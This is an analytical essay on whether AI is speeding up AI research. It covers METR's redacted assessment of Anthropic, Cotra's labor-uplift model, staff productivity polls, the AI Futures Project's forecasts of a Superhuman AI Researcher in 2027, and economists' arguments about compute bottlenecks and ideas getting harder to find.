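METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks that other factors probably played a large part when the pace picked up in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The AI Futures Project calculated that if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone is speeding progress up by about 1.7 times, and it based its new forecasts on that number (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR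 described the 80% as substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

According to Brinsa, one researcher described to METR how AI could be having this effect. Staff used to leave some experiments untried because testing a single idea took a day or two of coding, but now that AI does the coding, they test far more ideas.

The best rival explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error on problems with checkable answers so that they work through a problem before responding. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the slope of the ordinary Epoch index also doubled suddenly in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Nearly all of that increase came from OpenAI. Anthropic's trend didn't change then, but it steepened by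 a similar factor in late 2025. If AI-assisted research were now doubling the pace on top of the gains from reasoning models, one might expect the leading edge of the industry to be moving at four times its old rate, but each company has sped up only once. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup shouldn't be the same event as OpenAI's, a year later.

nostalgebraist's explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered at the start. It could also explain why the pace stayed high, since OpenAI's trend stayed steep after its own break. However, METR thinks that AI was sustaining Anthropic's pace by October 2026. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this, so outsiders can't tell whether METR's evidence rebuts nostalgebraist's explanation.

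### What the redactions keep from readers

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and identify which findings depended on the redacted information. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version also omits acceleration figures for the individual stages of training. One of the quoted researchers, identified only as L, prefers an explanation other than AI, according to dprkay, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

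Readers therefore get METR's conclusions but only part of the evidence that persuaded METR, the AECI analysis. The gap is most frustrating on the question Harris's forecast depends on. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Anthropic withheld the analysis behind this finding.

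Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much."

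Mowshowitz thinks the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence. METR says its judgment rested on more than benchmarks, but it also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason not to assume that evidence was decisive. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also acknowledges that it has some incentive to be gentle, because criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access.

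### Why doubling the pace takes much faster researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes from more training compute and from better software, meaning methods that get more out of the same compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup has to come from software. In the example from Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace means multiplying effective computing power by 81 in a year instead of 9. Compute still provides a factor of 3, so software must provide a factor of 27 instead of its usual 3, which is three normal years of software progress in one. If compute normally contributes a third of progress rather than half, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast as usual. Cotra estimates a speedup of about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible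 for all of it.

Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labor and on experiment compute, the computing power used to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally and the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of each:

rate of software progress ∝ √labor × √experiment compute

If AI adds only labor, doubling the rate takes four times as much labor and tripling it takes nine times as much, so the labor uplift would have to be between 4 and 9.

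The last step is to account for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that has been going at double speed for months has already used up many of the easy improvements, so it needs more labor to keep the same pace. Cotra settles on an uplift of perhaps 10, though much more or much less is plausible. She compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and who reads, thinks and types at that speed. Giving each researcher a team of ten would be different, because a team has to hold meetings and explain things to its members.

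The result is very sensitive to the assumed acceleration. If the acceleration is 1.4 times instead of 2, and compute and software contribute equally, software progress has to be only 1.8 times as fast, and the labor uplift needed at the start is about 3. The argument assumes the doubling, so it can't be evidence for it.

### What staff report about their own speed

The main reason to favor Cotra's figure is that it is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's employees report. That number is an average from informal polls on Slack, the workplace chat service. In October, employees voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the company's most capable internal model made them at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

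METR (2026) had already been skeptical of a more formal survey of Anthropic's staff. In its review of the company's February risk report, it thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing was flawed. METR had also found in its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

That research includes a randomized trial from early 2025, in which METR let software developers use AI tools on some tasks and not on others. The developers believed that AI was making them faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. The slowdown result is out of date because today's tools are much stronger, but the trial is still a good reason not to treat developers' impressions of their speed as measurements.

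It is also unclear what people mean when they report a multiple. After Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, for a real fourfold speedup, Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considered it very unlikely that Claude was that valuable at the time. Someone who votes for "12x" may be thinking of the tasks they hand to Claude and leaving out the time they spend deciding which experiments to run.

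The match between 10 and 12 supports Cotra's account only weakly, because one number comes from a simplified model with uncertain inputs and the other is based on emoji.

### Code output and automation levels

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person was flat until the end of 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and the rise sped up in 2026 as models began to work by themselves for longer. (Tom's Hardware gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025, which differs mainly in including the first year of growth.)

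Unlike the polls, this figure is a count, but Anthropic warns that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. When code becomes easier to write, people also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a tool that saves someone ten minutes a month.

An eightfold rise in code is compatible with a labor uplift well above 1 but well below 8, and with an even smaller acceleration. If coding is half of research work, AI speeds up only the coding, and the two halves combine as labor and compute do in Cotra's model, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If half of the code is also padding, so that useful output rose only fourfold, the uplift is 2. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and the models that Anthropic's staff were using in October were better than those from the spring.

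In another internal test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was making the code run about 52 times as fast, Tom's Hardware reports. That speedup applies to one program, and Anthropic does not train its models 52 times as fast as before. AI also does best on problems like this one, where the result is easy to measure. On the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May.

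Anthropic's chart of automation levels is more relevant to Harris's claim because it tracks Claude's role in the research rather than the volume of output. The September figure, that Claude leads 26% of model research and development, comes from this tracking. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

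Anthropic itself decides which tasks count as led by Claude, and "leading" still means working under human supervision. The percentage also doesn't measure how much faster research goes, because research would still have to wait for the work people kept, which may well include the decisions that are hardest to hand over.

### The tasks AI still does badly

Two weeks after its assessment of Anthropic, METR published tests of the capabilities of publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the second half of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

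The update extends METR's best-known chart, which rates models by their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete successfully. METR measures length by having people do a large set of tasks and recording how long each one takes them, so a four-hour task is one that takes a person four hours, however long the AI spends on it. In the earlier chart, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*. That is an eightfold increase per year. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

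Models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers found none of the designs useful. METR also found that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The evaluation-design task is a small part of the work an AI lab would have to hand over to AI for recursive self-improvement. It requires deciding what is worth measuring and whether a measurement means anything, which METR's staff do professionally. The result applies to public models, and Anthropic's internal models may be better at the task. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thinks researchers need to do much more work to understand how models perform on them.

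The difference between the two kinds of task arises because developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check each attempt, as in coding and mathematics. This is much harder for choosing a research direction, since nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. AECI and the time horizon both use tasks that someone can grade, so both could keep rising steeply while AI's judgment improved more slowly.

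### OpenAI and Google

No comparable assessment is public for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. METR and Redwood Research have also worked inside OpenAI, but on a three-week exercise to find weaknesses in how the company monitors its own AI agents.

dprkay reads a graph OpenAI released about AI use in its research as showing that its researchers at the 90th percentile of use were spending about $7,500 a day on AI by 15 August, twice as much as on 10 July. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers rely heavily and increasingly on AI, but spending could double without the models improving any faster.

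OpenAI's public benchmark scores don't show a recent acceleration like Anthropic's. nostalgebraist reads OpenAI's trend as roughly straight since the break in 2024. That may reflect which models OpenAI chooses to release, since Anthropic's acceleration was also much less obvious before METR added the unreleased models. So it is risky to apply METR's figure to "the labs" in general, as people do when they cite it to support Harris's claim.

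### People still run the research

The assessment mostly describes AI helping people do research. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. METR does not claim that Claude is improving itself without people, and none of the other measures, including AECI and the Slack polls, was designed to detect that.

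A doubled pace of research is also different from a self-sustaining loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating by itself. In a self-sustaining loop, better models supply more research labor, which produces more progress and therefore better models. Each round of improvement has to add more to the next than the previous round did, even if the lab gets no more chips.

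Davidson infers from METR's findings that a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labor, which roughly doubled the pace of research before a shortage of computing power limited it. This is evidence against the view of some economists that such a shortage would prevent any large speedup. A shortage could still limit progress later, if AI makes labor so plentiful that every idea has to wait for computing power. The findings led Davidson to expect full automation sooner and to consider an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely, but still far from inevitable.

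## The case for full automation of AI research in 2027

METR's assessment led several forecasters to bring their dates forward, some of them into 2027. Davidson gives the simplest reason, that AI was both better at AI research and improving faster than Davidson had realized. Suppose a forecaster had expected full automation in four years, then learned that AI had already made the first year's progress and was now improving twice as fast. The remaining three years of progress would take 18 months, even if the pace never rose again.

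A bolder version of the argument adds that progress will speed up, because better AI will do more of the research that produces better AI. People who argue for 2027 take this possibility very seriously, but most of their forecasting methods don't depend on it.

### From a doubled pace to ten times the labor

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes four to nine times as much research labor at the start, but about ten times as much today, because ideas get harder to find. Normally, a lab roughly offsets this by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. Once AI speeds up software progress, the lab uses up ideas faster, but its human staff still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the extra labor needed.

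For example, suppose software progress has to go 2.5 times as fast, and a normal year of progress makes the next improvement 1.5 times as hard to find. Only the square root of labor counts in Cotra's model, so the faster pace takes 6.25 times the labor at first. After four months, the lab has made ten months of normal progress, but its hiring and chip purchases can make up for only four of them. The other six months make improvements about 1.22 times as hard to find (the square root of 1.5), and compensating for that takes 1.5 times as much labor. The required uplift therefore rises from 6.25 to 9.4 after four months, and it would reach 21 after a full year.

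The 1.5 in this example is invented, but any figure above 1 has the same two consequences. If METR is right about the pace and its cause, the uplift at Anthropic today must be larger than a simple conversion suggests. AI must also keep getting better at research just to keep progress at twice its old rate. If Claude's contribution stopped growing, Anthropic's progress would gradually slow towards that old rate.

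In April, Redwood Research published a more generous estimate, in which a fourfold labor speedup makes AI progress 1.75 times as fast. For the same speedup, Cotra's model gives 1.5 if software supplied half of past progress and 1.67 if it supplied two thirds, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. On Redwood's numbers, doubling the pace of progress would take somewhat more than a fourfold labor speedup, so the estimate of tenfold may be too high.

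Redwood's post also stated in advance what would justify a much earlier forecast. At the time, its author's best guess was that AI made Anthropic's staff only about 1.55 times as fast. If the true figure were 4, the author's median forecast for AI that could replace a lab's programmers would move from four years away to about 1.3, and the median for parity with human AI researchers would move from five years away to about 2.5, or roughly October 2028. Cotra's figure is well above 4, and even Redwood's own conversion puts the speedup above 4. Someone who doubted the spring survey but accepted METR's conclusions would therefore have to expect automation much sooner, though by this rule still a year after Harris's window closes.

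An uplift this large surprised many forecasters because the models still seemed limited. Linch, a blogger who wants governments to consider a pause, notes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) that the models of mid-2026 could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but could not run a medium-sized internet business by themselves. Linch infers that AI research must be more like mathematics than like entrepreneurship. If so, AI could automate AI research while remaining bad at many ordinary jobs, and its failures at those jobs are weak evidence that automation is far off. Failures within research itself, such as the useless evaluation designs that METR got from public models, are stronger evidence.

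### When each round is faster than the last

Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect that AI will speed researchers up more and more as it improves. In her post's subtitle, she writes that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year, which would be by about November 2027. Linch similarly suggests that a doubled pace this year may soon become a fourfold pace and then an eightfold one.

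Such a series is possible, but a doubled pace doesn't guarantee it. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Some of the gain can be lost at the second link if experiments need more chips, and at the third as good ideas run out.

This can be turned into a simple condition. Call a fixed gain in capability a round. Let *a* be the factor by which each round multiplies research labor, and *d* the factor by which each round is harder than the one before. If effort rises with the square root of labor, as in Cotra's model, then

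time for the next round = time for this round × *d* / √*a*

and the rounds get shorter whenever √*a* is greater than *d*. The table shows two imaginary labs whose first round takes 12 months. For both, each round is 1.5 times as hard as the last. In the first lab every round quadruples the research labor, which doubles the effort. In the second, every round only doubles the labor, which raises the effort by a factor of 1.41.

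| Round | Labor quadruples each round | Labor doubles each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 12.7 months |
| 3 | 6.8 months | 13.5 months |
| 4 | 5.1 months | 14.3 months |
| 5 | 3.8 months | 15.2 months |
| All five | 36.6 months | 67.7 months |

The second lab slows down even though its AI workforce doubles with every round. Just 6% more effort per round, from new chips for instance, would keep its pace steady. Real labs do keep buying chips, which helps them whether their pace would otherwise rise or fall. But *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can make dramatic differences to when things happen, and the table shows why. Nobody has measured *a* or *d* well enough to tell which of the two labs a real one resembles.

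Given the recent evidence, Davidson now considers the first of the three links, from better models to more labor, much stronger than before. The third is a little stronger, because part of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models), rather than from greater effort. Davidson adds that people who doubt that AI caused the speedup still can't dismiss it. If progress became faster without much more research labor, a given amount of research must be producing more progress than expected, which strengthens the third link instead of the first.

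The second link is the least settled, and Davidson is less confident of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project is. Even if the loop never accelerates, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and thinks the world could not handle that either.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The most detailed case for 2027 comes from the AI Futures Project. Its main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would choose over the best human researchers. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive.

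| Method | What it relies on | Date for SAR | Harris's window (January to October 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 | Inside |
| Labor uplift | Staff reports of their own speedup | Mid-2028 | After |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude does | Late 2027 | At the end or after |
| Uplift per index point | Each point of capability adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 | Inside or after |
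| Davidson's toy model | Software progress alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 | Probably inside |
| AI Futures Model | The group's full model, fitted to METR's estimate | February 2027 | Inside |

The research taste method is the simplest. It extends the recent rate of improvement in a straight line until AI's taste is good enough for an SAR, and it assumes that automation brings no further acceleration. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty in the parameters. This method best supports the claim that a 2027 date doesn't require compounding. Its weakness is the trend it extends, because taste is harder to measure than coding.

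The labor uplift method grew out of an earlier method for programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would value more than all of its human software engineers. They had relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete, but nobody knew what length would correspond to replacing a programmer, or whether any finite length would. In August they said they preferred to use coding uplift.

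The AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an AI that gives no help leaves people working at exactly 1 times their normal speed. In the two informal figures from Anthropic's staff, fourfold in March and twelvefold in October, the excess over 1 rose from 3 to 11 in seven months, doubling about every 3.7 months. At that rate, staff would report 100 times their normal speed in about October 2027 and 400 times in about June 2028. (This is an illustration based on two points, not the AI Futures Project's own fit.) The forecast therefore depends on which multiple means that the company no longer needs its researchers, and choosing 400 instead of 100 delays the date by eight months. The AI Futures Project thinks that an exponential may be too cautious a curve, which would make the true date earlier, but that staff may overstate their speedup, which would make it later.

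The forecasters estimated the automation levels by extending the chart in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Their answer is similar to that of Todd, who had extended the same chart to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that the chart implies an intelligence explosion is near, points out that its highest level was still at 0%. Even that level seems to describe full autonomy on individual tasks rather than an AI that builds its own successor. Since the top level has no trend yet, any date for full automation has to be extrapolated from the levels below it.

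Each point gained on the capabilities index must recently have been adding more uplift than the one before. If this trend continues at the same rate, and staff reports are accurate, the method based on uplift per index point projects an SAR in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole rise in uplift has happened since then, so the trend is steeper and the date moves up to July 2027.

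The table of imaginary labs left open whether better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips. Davidson's toy model assumes it can, and on that assumption superintelligence arrives in around a year. The AI Futures Project concludes that an SAR would come sometime in 2027, since the AI that does the research would have to arrive before the superintelligence it builds.

### The February 2027 result

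The earliest date in the table comes from the most elaborate method. The AI Futures Model simulates how AI, labor and compute affect one another, and the forecasters run it many times with different assumptions about uncertain quantities. After METR's assessment, they kept only the runs in which AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date at which those runs reached an SAR was February 2027.

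The surviving runs are unusual. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used the assumptions of the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. That speedup then happened, and Lifland and colleagues think the cause of the mismatch was an error in the model rather than bad luck. They examined several possible reasons for the error, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

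That matters for the February date, because filtering the model's runs doesn't correct faults in the model itself. In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste already matches that of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is part of why an SAR follows so quickly. But AI might have sped up research by writing code and running experiments far better than the model predicted, while its taste lagged. The lab would then show the same 1.7 times acceleration but be much further from an SAR. Anthropic describes Claude as strong at executing well-specified experiments and weak at choosing goals, which resembles this second case.

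A stricter filter, which requires AI to have been speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026, gives later dates, because most of the runs that reach 1.7 in November rose even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

The 1.7 figure is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. With the same 80% share, AI would multiply the pace by about 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end. The low end is no higher than the forecasters' figure for May, so if it is correct, AI's effect on the pace has hardly grown since the spring and the model's prediction was off by less.

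Most of the dates in the table fall within about a year of one another, but they are not independent. Most rely on Anthropic's benchmark scores, its staff's impressions of their own speed, its classification of its own research tasks, and METR's reading of the company's records. A flaw in those figures, or something peculiar to Anthropic, would shift several dates at once.

### How far the forecasters moved

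The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasters later expected this to happen later than in the scenario, then began moving their dates earlier again. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 that spring, and that Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the member who expected an SAR soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

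Less than three months later, Lifland and his co-authors on the November update all thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They calculated that Anthropic's AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change.

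Kokotajlo has not moderated his view since. When he debated Erdil on Patel's podcast in late November, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel was struck by how much they agreed on, since both think even Erdil's figure justifies serious preparation.

Todd's change of mind is in some ways more informative, because Todd had resisted the idea in the spring. Claude Mythos Preview had just scored far above Anthropic's trend, and Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually big training run. Todd expected AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years if existing trends continued, and in one to two years (spring 2027 to spring 2028) if progress was accelerating. Todd also listed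 evidence that would settle the question, including whether the next one or two big models were above trend and whether anyone could produce better estimates of uplift. By November, Anthropic's newer models had stayed on the steeper trend, and METR had concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Two of Todd's other indicators come from markets rather than from the labs' own accounts. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. The cost of renting AI chips, which had normally fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months, as it would if better software were making each chip more valuable. Both figures have more ordinary explanations. Anthropic grows faster than OpenAI, so its rising share of the total pushes up the combined growth rate, and the popularity of coding agents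 might explain a temporary shortage of chips. Still, the figures show that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 wasn't limited to Anthropic's benchmarks.

In October, Todd also checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, and Todd's own turned out to have been too slow (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). For readers who think the doubled pace was a one-time jump, Linch cites another of Todd's extrapolations, in which superhuman AI could still arrive as early as 2028 or 2029.

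The forecasting group Sentinel similarly moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) in the government technology publication Nextgov/FCW. That is a large change for one autumn, but 2028 is still after the period Harris described, and superhuman AI is a more demanding milestone than automated AI research.

Among the main advocates, Mowshowitz is the most cautious about the date. In early November he wrote that a naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. Nine days later, he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%," and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slows development and nothing close to an SAR exists by the end of 2028.

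Mowshowitz also thinks that many of the large revisions in November corrected old mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for instance, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace to METR's for months, so forecasters who believed them had little reason to be surprised when METR agreed. On this reading, the revisions add little new evidence, because the several careful groups that moved in the same direction within two weeks had all read the same document.

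### How these forecasts compare with Harris's claim

Harris recorded his interview before METR published, so the insiders he described couldn't have been repeating these forecasts. They may have seen some of the same evidence, since Anthropic's staff had used the unreleased models and seen the company's figures. When outside forecasters saw part of that evidence in November, several gave dates in 2027. This makes it more believable that insiders sincerely said 3 to 12 months in October.

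The forecast dates only partly overlap with Harris's window. Three of the AI Futures Project's methods can give a month between January and October 2027, and so could Davidson's toy model, but the others point to the end of 2027 or to 2028. A forecast that an SAR will probably arrive "in 2027" also includes November and December. If the chance for the whole year were 60% and each month were equally likely, the chance by the end of October would be 50%. It would be lower if later months were more likely, as one would expect when progress is speeding up.

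An SAR is also defined by what it can do, while Harris was asked about a process that no longer includes people. A company with an SAR could keep its human researchers, even if it would choose the SAR over them if it had to. Mowshowitz lists separate dates to forecast for the arrival of an AI with a given capability and for the point when AI has taken over the research and humans are "functionally out of the loop."

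Even if a company handed everything over to an SAR, self-improvement would take time, because the SAR would have to design, train and test a successor, which would then have to start on the next one. If the SAR arrived in September 2027, the later of the two research taste dates, people could be out of the loop by the end of October only if the company handed over the research almost at once, and a finished successor would probably not exist until after that. An SAR in February would give the company eight months for all of this. The February date therefore fits Harris's claim better than any other in the AI Futures Project's table, but it comes from a model that its own authors believe was wrong.

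## The case for a later date or a weaker effect

Some people who expect AI to keep improving quickly doubt that labs can speed up much without more chips, or that AI's skill at problems with clear answers will extend to the rest of research. Their objections are harder to answer than those of critics who dismiss talk of RSI as hype.

### What Erdil, Kokotajlo and Patel expect

Ege Erdil, a lab insider who works at Google DeepMind, thinks an intelligence explosion in the next few years is unlikely. In his November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, he traced most of their disagreement to the software-only singularity, a scenario in which better AI keeps speeding up AI research with roughly the same chips and real-world data. The loop runs through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it stops, and it might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence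 doesn't justify much confidence in this scenario, and he put its chance at 10 to 20% over the next three years.

This helps explain how Erdil gives AI a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029 yet has a median of 2040 for full automation. Both milestones come early if the loop takes off, but otherwise progress has to wait for new chips and data. He still expects a lot of progress in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

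Kokotajlo expects that once AI research is fully automated, progress will probably accelerate a lot, and that automated researchers will solve present weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data. Other people expect a later date because of these weaknesses, and anyone who doubts that AI research will speed itself up can't assume that automated researchers will solve them.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defends a prediction of superintelligence by 2030, a later date than Kokotajlo's. He imagines AI that is unusually good at machine learning research making as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

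According to Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. At the AI labs, AI's share of the work and its productivity have risen fast, so the case for a weaker effect depends mostly on bottlenecks. Most of these would slow recursive self-improvement as Harris described it without preventing it. But if AI can't judge which research is worth doing, people have to stay in the loop.

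### When experiments need more chips

Suppose a lab's AI does the work of a hundred times as many researchers as the lab has now, but the lab buys no more chips. Research goes much faster if careful thought can replace experiments, but if every idea needs a large experiment before anyone can trust it, the extra researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is above 1, labor and compute can largely stand in for each other. When it is below 1, a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. If the two are equally important and both start at 1, the standard formula is

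research effort = (½ × compute^*ρ* + ½ × labor^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The table shows how many times research effort grows if labor increases and experiment compute stays the same.

| Labor | *σ* = 2.58 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 0.7 | *σ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 100 times as much | 35 | 10 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | No ceiling | 5.0 | 1 |

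Cotra's square-root model is the case where *σ* is 1. If *σ* is 0.7, a lab with infinitely many brilliant researchers would get only five times as much done. The 0.7 comes from an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that an elasticity this low would be enough to make a software-only singularity fizzle out. Epoch acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

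Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily AI labs can substitute computing power for researchers. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how each company's mix of researchers and chips changed with the relative cost of the two. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs shifted their spending heavily towards it. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that the two are easy to swap.

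But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may not be very informative about today's much larger models. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, which counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models each lab could afford. As models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs spent a larger share of their budgets on compute. That suggests labs needed the experiments and couldn't replace them with labor. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

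The same data therefore support both the most optimistic and the most pessimistic columns of the table. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Nobody outside the labs knew how much compute went to experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular.

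Even a good estimate of the elasticity from past data might not hold for a hundredfold jump in labor. In an online discussion of the work, Whitfill agreed that the elasticity could fall over time. AI progress might then accelerate for a while and fizzle out once the elasticity dropped below 1. This matters for a forecast of the next year only if that limit is close. METR saw no clear bottleneck over that period, and labs can add more chips.

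### When ideas get harder to find

Whitfill and Wu later joined a larger group of economists, many of them at universities, who tried to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human labor, chips or other outside inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older model of innovation in which each discovery affects how hard the next one is. The acceleration can become self-sustaining before AI does all the research.

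Suppose a lab's algorithms become twice as efficient. To keep improving at the same percentage rate, the lab has to make gains that are twice as large in absolute terms. If better algorithms make further gains only 1.41 times as large, its growth rate falls by 29%. AI adds a second route, because better algorithms also produce better AI, which helps find the next improvements. In this example, the AI's help has to multiply the gains by another 1.41 just to keep the rate steady, and by more than that to make it rise. (The numbers are invented. In the paper's terms, the elasticities of the two routes must add up to more than 1.)

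Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first route alone is far from enough, so steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Studies of AI software find the same. Fast progress can obscure this. The compute needed to match the language-prediction performance of GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5 times a year, but the labs' research budgets grew enormously over the same period.

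The group also calculated that, for progress to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reported speedups among engineers, they estimated that each point had been adding about 9% since coding agents came into use, which suggests that progress was not sustaining its own acceleration. Over a ten-point gain, 9% a point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while 15% makes it 4 times as productive.

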